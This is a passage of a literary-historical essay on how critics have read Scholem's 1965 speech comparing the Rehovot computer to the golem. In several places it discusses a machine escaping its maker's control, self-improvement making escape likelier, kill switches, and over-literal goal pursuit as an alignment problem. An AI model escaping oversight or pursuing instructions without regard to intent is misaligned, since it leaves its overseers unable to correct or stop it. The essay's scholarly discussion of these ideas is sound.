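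The passage on control also makes two of the computer's advantages over the golem less reassuring, though Scholem did not say so in the speech. He had praised the computer for shrinking, but a golem can escape its maker's control without getting bigger. He had also praised it for learning to improve itself, but a creature that can do so is more likely to escape control than one that cannot.

The text does not support too solemn a reading. Scholem was a guest at a celebration, and he did not explain how a computer might destroy the world. In the same speech, he calls the creation of a golem "an affirmation of the productive and creative power of Man". He had also just denied that the computer had any spontaneous intelligence, so he can hardly have expected it to plot against anyone. In Collet's paraphrase, Scholem makes his plea because the new golem is as unwise as the old one, and he hopes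 that it will not escape its creator and spread destruction.

This is a real but modest worry that a powerful servant with no judgement of its own is safe only as long as its maker pays attention. It does not depend on any prediction about clever machines. Scholem addressed his plea to both the golem and Pekeris, but by his own account of the computer, only Pekeris could have understood it.

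## How later readers have understood the comparison

Battegay notes in *The Secret of the Cyborgs* that Norbert Wiener compared the computer with the golem of Prague before Scholem did. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener called the machine the "modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague".

Wiener's short book is about three subjects on which he thought cybernetics touched religion: machines that learn, machines that make other machines in their own image, and the joint work of people and machines. He begins with someone who builds a game-playing machine and then plays against it. This person has taken on the role of "a limited creator", and Wiener asks whether any creator can play a significant game with its own creature. His precedents are the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, whom God made. Wiener concludes that the conflict is real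 only if God is less than omnipotent and might lose. A programmer is far from omnipotent and so can lose to a machine that learns.

Wiener connected the third subject with old legends about magic and with moral traps he thought his own generation was likely to fall into. Maya Barzilai discusses him alongside two novelists in her book *Golem* (2016). According to Cohen's review, *The Mutable Monster*, she treats his golem as a metaphor for the tension between autonomous creation and enslavement.

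Scholem probably did not get the computer's name from Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* Wiener signed the preface on 30 August 1963 and the book came out in 1964, but Maariv had printed the name "Golem" by the end of 1963. The idea could have reached Rehovot earlier, since Wiener had lectured on the same themes at Yale and near Paris in 1962, though there is no sign that it did. Scholem could have read the book before his speech in June 1965, in which he gave Wiener a share of the credit for the modern golem.

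The comparison may also have had a local source. In *Golems* (1990), a set of messages by Fraade, Hardison and colleagues on an email list for humanities scholars, Itamar Even-Zohar of Tel Aviv recalled that Israelis of his generation called computers "the golem" in the 1950s, meaning that the machines were brainless. He thought the joke was probably a reply to "electronic brain", the Hebrew term used before the modern word for a computer existed. In Hebrew, *golem* can also mean an idiot, and Even-Zohar quoted a popular song from his childhood that tells a "golem" to take a hammer and get to work.

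This is one man's memory after more than thirty years, but it fits the newspapers' frequent use of "electronic brain". If he is right, some of Scholem's audience would have heard "Golem No. 1" as something like "Dummy No. 1", and Scholem's achievement was to link an existing insult to a distinguished tradition.

### Kabbalah as an ancestor of computing

Of all the speech's readers, Collet comes closest to treating the comparison as history. Her subtitle calls Rabbi Loew the inspiration of the cyberneticians. She divides stories of artificial creatures into two kinds. In "magical" stories, such as those of Pygmalion and Pinocchio, a craftsman makes a figure and can only wish for it to live. A higher power grants the wish, and all ends well. In "Promethean" stories, the maker tries to seize the secret of life, then loses control of the creature. She places both the golem and the computer in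 the Promethean group. She includes the computer because she believes its founders wanted to reproduce the human mind rather than build a calculating machine, and that von Neumann in particular took his own brain as the model.

Collet's evidence for a line of descent from the golem to the computer is thin, and some of it counts against one. Following the sociologist Philippe Breton, she writes that von Neumann chose vacuum tubes against the advice of engineers because a tube, like a neuron, either passes a pulse or does not. This is doubtful, since Eckert and Mauchly were already building a computer with thousands of tubes when von Neumann met them in 1944. Even if it were true, it would trace the computer's two symbols to biology rather than the Hebrew alphabet. The link through Wiener is also weak, because Collet herself suggests that his parents' silence about being Jewish had made any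 tie to Jewish tradition unthinkable for him. That would explain why he compared his upbringing to Pygmalion's statue rather than a golem.

Collet also argues, in support of Scholem's comparison of letters and digits, that if nature is written in the language of mathematics, as Galileo held, then 0 and 1 are building blocks of the world just as the Hebrew letters are. This does not follow, because an equation for the tides is equally true in binary, decimal or Roman numerals. Even in a mathematical universe, 0 and 1 would have no special standing among the digits.

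Her reading of Scholem's comparison of energy is better supported. In her paraphrase, the old golem drew on the energy of speech, through a Name of God that was "fully interpreted, expressed and differentiated". The electric golem also depends on differentiation within a system of signs. Scholem therefore seems to have meant more than that each golem has a source of power, which partly answers the objection that electricity carries no instructions.

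Collet's answer to whether programmers really are the "new Kabbalists" is psychological, and it is the best part of her case. It does not depend on von Neumann having learned anything from Rabbi Loew. She quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that in ordinary science people are given a world and have to find its rules, whereas in computing they supply the rules and the computer creates the world. A programmer can come to feel like the god of a small universe, and may then mistake its rules for those of the real one.

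Like the name Golem Aleph, the French word for a computer came from a scholar of old texts, who found a religious name for a machine that engineers had built without his help. In 1955 IBM France asked Jacques Perret, who taught Latin philology at the Sorbonne, to suggest a name for its new machines. He proposed *ordinateur*, which dictionaries listed as an adjective for God, who puts the world in order. Collet remarks that Perret had probably never seen a computer.

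### The charge of cliché

Ivan Capeller, who teaches at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, calls the affinity between Kabbalistic theories of language and modern software a "major cultural cliché" in *The Golem Allegories* (2017). His examples are Scholem's "enthusiastic assessments" of the golem of Rehovot and Umberto Eco's novel *Foucault's Pendulum*, in which a character names his computer Abulafia, after a medieval Kabbalist. According to Capeller, the standard view treats Kabbalah as a magical forerunner of the abstract logic behind computers, an argument he says has "nothing but metaphorical value".

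Capeller still sees some value in the cliché because it raises the question of whether words have real power or only a metaphorical kind, and the answer depends on what one takes language to be. Critics usually treat the golem as a myth about the dangers of science, like Faust or Frankenstein. Capeller agrees with scholars who find the Jewish legend more optimistic, and he also proposes reading it as an allegory. In this he follows Walter Benjamin, the critic and lifelong friend of Scholem. The German Romantics had ranked allegory below myth because they considered its meaning fixed and lifeless. Benjamin thought this fixed meaning was useful because it lets a reader stand back and examine assumptions that a living myth hides.

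Capeller's main example is Benjamin's allegory of a chess-playing puppet with a dwarf hidden inside who makes the moves. Capeller treats the golem as both puppet and dwarf, rejecting the obvious match of the golem with the puppet and the rabbi with the dwarf. For him, the golem is an image of human beings as flawed creatures caught between animal and machine. He also draws two practical questions from the allegory: what someone must know to animate a body, and what language can control an automatic machine once it is running.

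Capeller is right that the link is a metaphor, as the earlier comparison of letters with binary digits showed. But "enthusiastic" describes little of the speech. Capeller cites a Portuguese translation but quotes nothing from it where he makes the charge. The lines in the National Library of Israel's account include a good deal of mock congratulation and a request not to destroy the world, neither of which sounds enthusiastic. The comparison also wasn't a commonplace in 1965, when Wiener's book was a year old. Capeller's complaint applies better to people who have repeated Scholem's joke as a discovery.

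Scholem's speech already contained Capeller's second question, in the legend he told about a machine that runs on a written word and stops only when somebody removes the word.

### The missing spark

Charlotte Klein, one of the earliest readers of the speech, took it as a statement about human beings. Her review of *The Messianic Idea in Judaism and Other Essays on Jewish Spirituality* appeared in the Dominican journal *New Blackfriars* after the British edition of 1971. She calls the speech "charming" and discusses it in two sentences at the end. She writes that the computers at Rehovot, like the golem, can only carry out the will of their masters. They lack "the divine spark which alone makes man a truly human being", by which she means the God-given ability to think independently and to love.

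The part about independent thought is close to Scholem, who found that both golems lacked the spontaneity of intelligence. Love seems to be Klein's own addition, since neither Collet nor the National Library mentions it when describing the speech. The spark may come from elsewhere in the same book. Earlier in the review, Klein explains a doctrine held by followers of the sixteenth-century Kabbalist Isaac Luria, that divine sparks are scattered throughout the universe and people must gather them in. But under that doctrine a spark could hardly be what sets people apart, because clay might contain one too.

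Rosen says almost the opposite in his Washington Examiner excerpt, where Scholem's golem and computer both receive a spark of intelligence and are both made in the image of their creators. The spark has some basis in the legend, where the rabbi lends the golem the power of his own mind. The claim about the image does not fit, at least in the usual sense, because Scholem said that the computer had been denied the beauty of the human form. Klein and Rosen can both be right about the spark if she means the power to begin a thought and he means borrowed intelligence that works only on the owner's behalf, which is roughly the position Scholem took.

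### A warning about control

Klein's reading leaves unexplained how a golem that could only do its master's will came to wreck the ghetto. Readers who take the speech as a warning have given different explanations, often because they have different legends in mind.

In the introduction to his book, Apprich says that Scholem was thinking of a golem that protected the ghetto and that the rabbi turned back into clay once the danger had passed. Nothing goes wrong in that version, so it contains no warning. Scholem told the version in which the rabbi forgets the Sabbath.

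Rosen, a lawyer and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, gives the warning the most weight. His book *Like Silicon From Clay* (2025) sorts opinions about AI by two questions, whether machines are becoming independent of people and whether the results are good. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton both expect independence, which Altman welcomes and Hinton fears. The legal scholar Orly Lobel sees AI as an extension of human abilities that can do good if people program it well. The linguist Noam Chomsky sees it as only a mechanical aid, and one that will degrade human life.

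Rosen credits Scholem with identifying the critical issue sixty years ago, and tells readers simply to replace "computer" with "artificial intelligence". But Scholem fits none of the four groups, because he denied that the computer had a mind of its own and still worried that a golem could outgrow its maker's control.

Rosen advises welcoming the technology, having companies adopt strict voluntary guidelines, and building in a "kill switch" in case of catastrophe. The legend best supports the kill switch, but the golem of Prague already had one that worked, and the rabbi forgot to use it. The story supports having someone check every Friday that the switch has been used at least as much as it supports having a switch, and it gives no reason to prefer voluntary guidelines to compulsory ones. Rosen's earlier essay, *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, had reached much the same view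 without the speech. It argues for human control from the Talmud, in which Rabbi Zeira meets an artificial man who cannot answer him and orders it back to dust.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, Rabbi Richard Baroff writes that the trouble with some golems was that they followed their instructions too literally, because they had no sense of context. He sees in this the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people intend and avoid what they do not. He praises Scholem's "foresight" and mentions his background in mathematics and logic. The New Republic's *The Magician* (2003) also calls the young Scholem "a gifted mathematician".

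Scholem's golem runs wild because the rabbi leaves it switched on, not because it misunderstands an order. The over-literal golem comes from Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 book, in which the rabbi's wife sends it for water and, as Capeller quotes the story, it goes on filling barrels that are already full "because no one told him to stop". Wiener drew the same moral from Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water. He wrote that a machine programmed to win a game will pursue victory by the rules and attend to nothing else. So the foresight Baroff admires belongs more to Wiener than to Scholem. The difference matters in practice because everyone can see a golem on the rampage, so a switch is enough to stop it, but someone first has to notice a golem that is quietly doing the wrong thing.

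Joffe (2012), in *The Postmodern Golem*, a book review for Jewish Ideas Daily, applies the speech to weapons. He expected that drones would soon decide for themselves whom to kill, and doubted that engineers could add an "artificial conscience" afterwards. He calls Scholem's closing plea "sardonic", which suits a speech that also proposed an institute for demonology but is a little harsh for a guest teasing his hosts. Like most of these readers, Joffe then drops the irony, saying that the plea "must also be ours". Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, likewise reports the plea without irony, as Scholem's hope for the golem and its "creators". Scholem had said "creator", meaning Pekeris, who was in the room, so the plural changes a joke about one man into an appeal to a profession.

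Applying the speech to present AI also requires revising two of its contrasts. AI systems now converse fluently, and they learned to do so by adjusting their own weights, which is far more than the learning "in some ways" that Scholem attributed to the computer.

This makes the warning more serious than it was in 1965, but also further from Scholem's own. He worried about a servant with no judgement, and his legend barely deals with one that might have judgement of its own. In 2008 Collet wrote that nobody would name a computer "Golem" again unless artificial intelligence made a tremendous leap. Baroff has since suggested "Golem AI".
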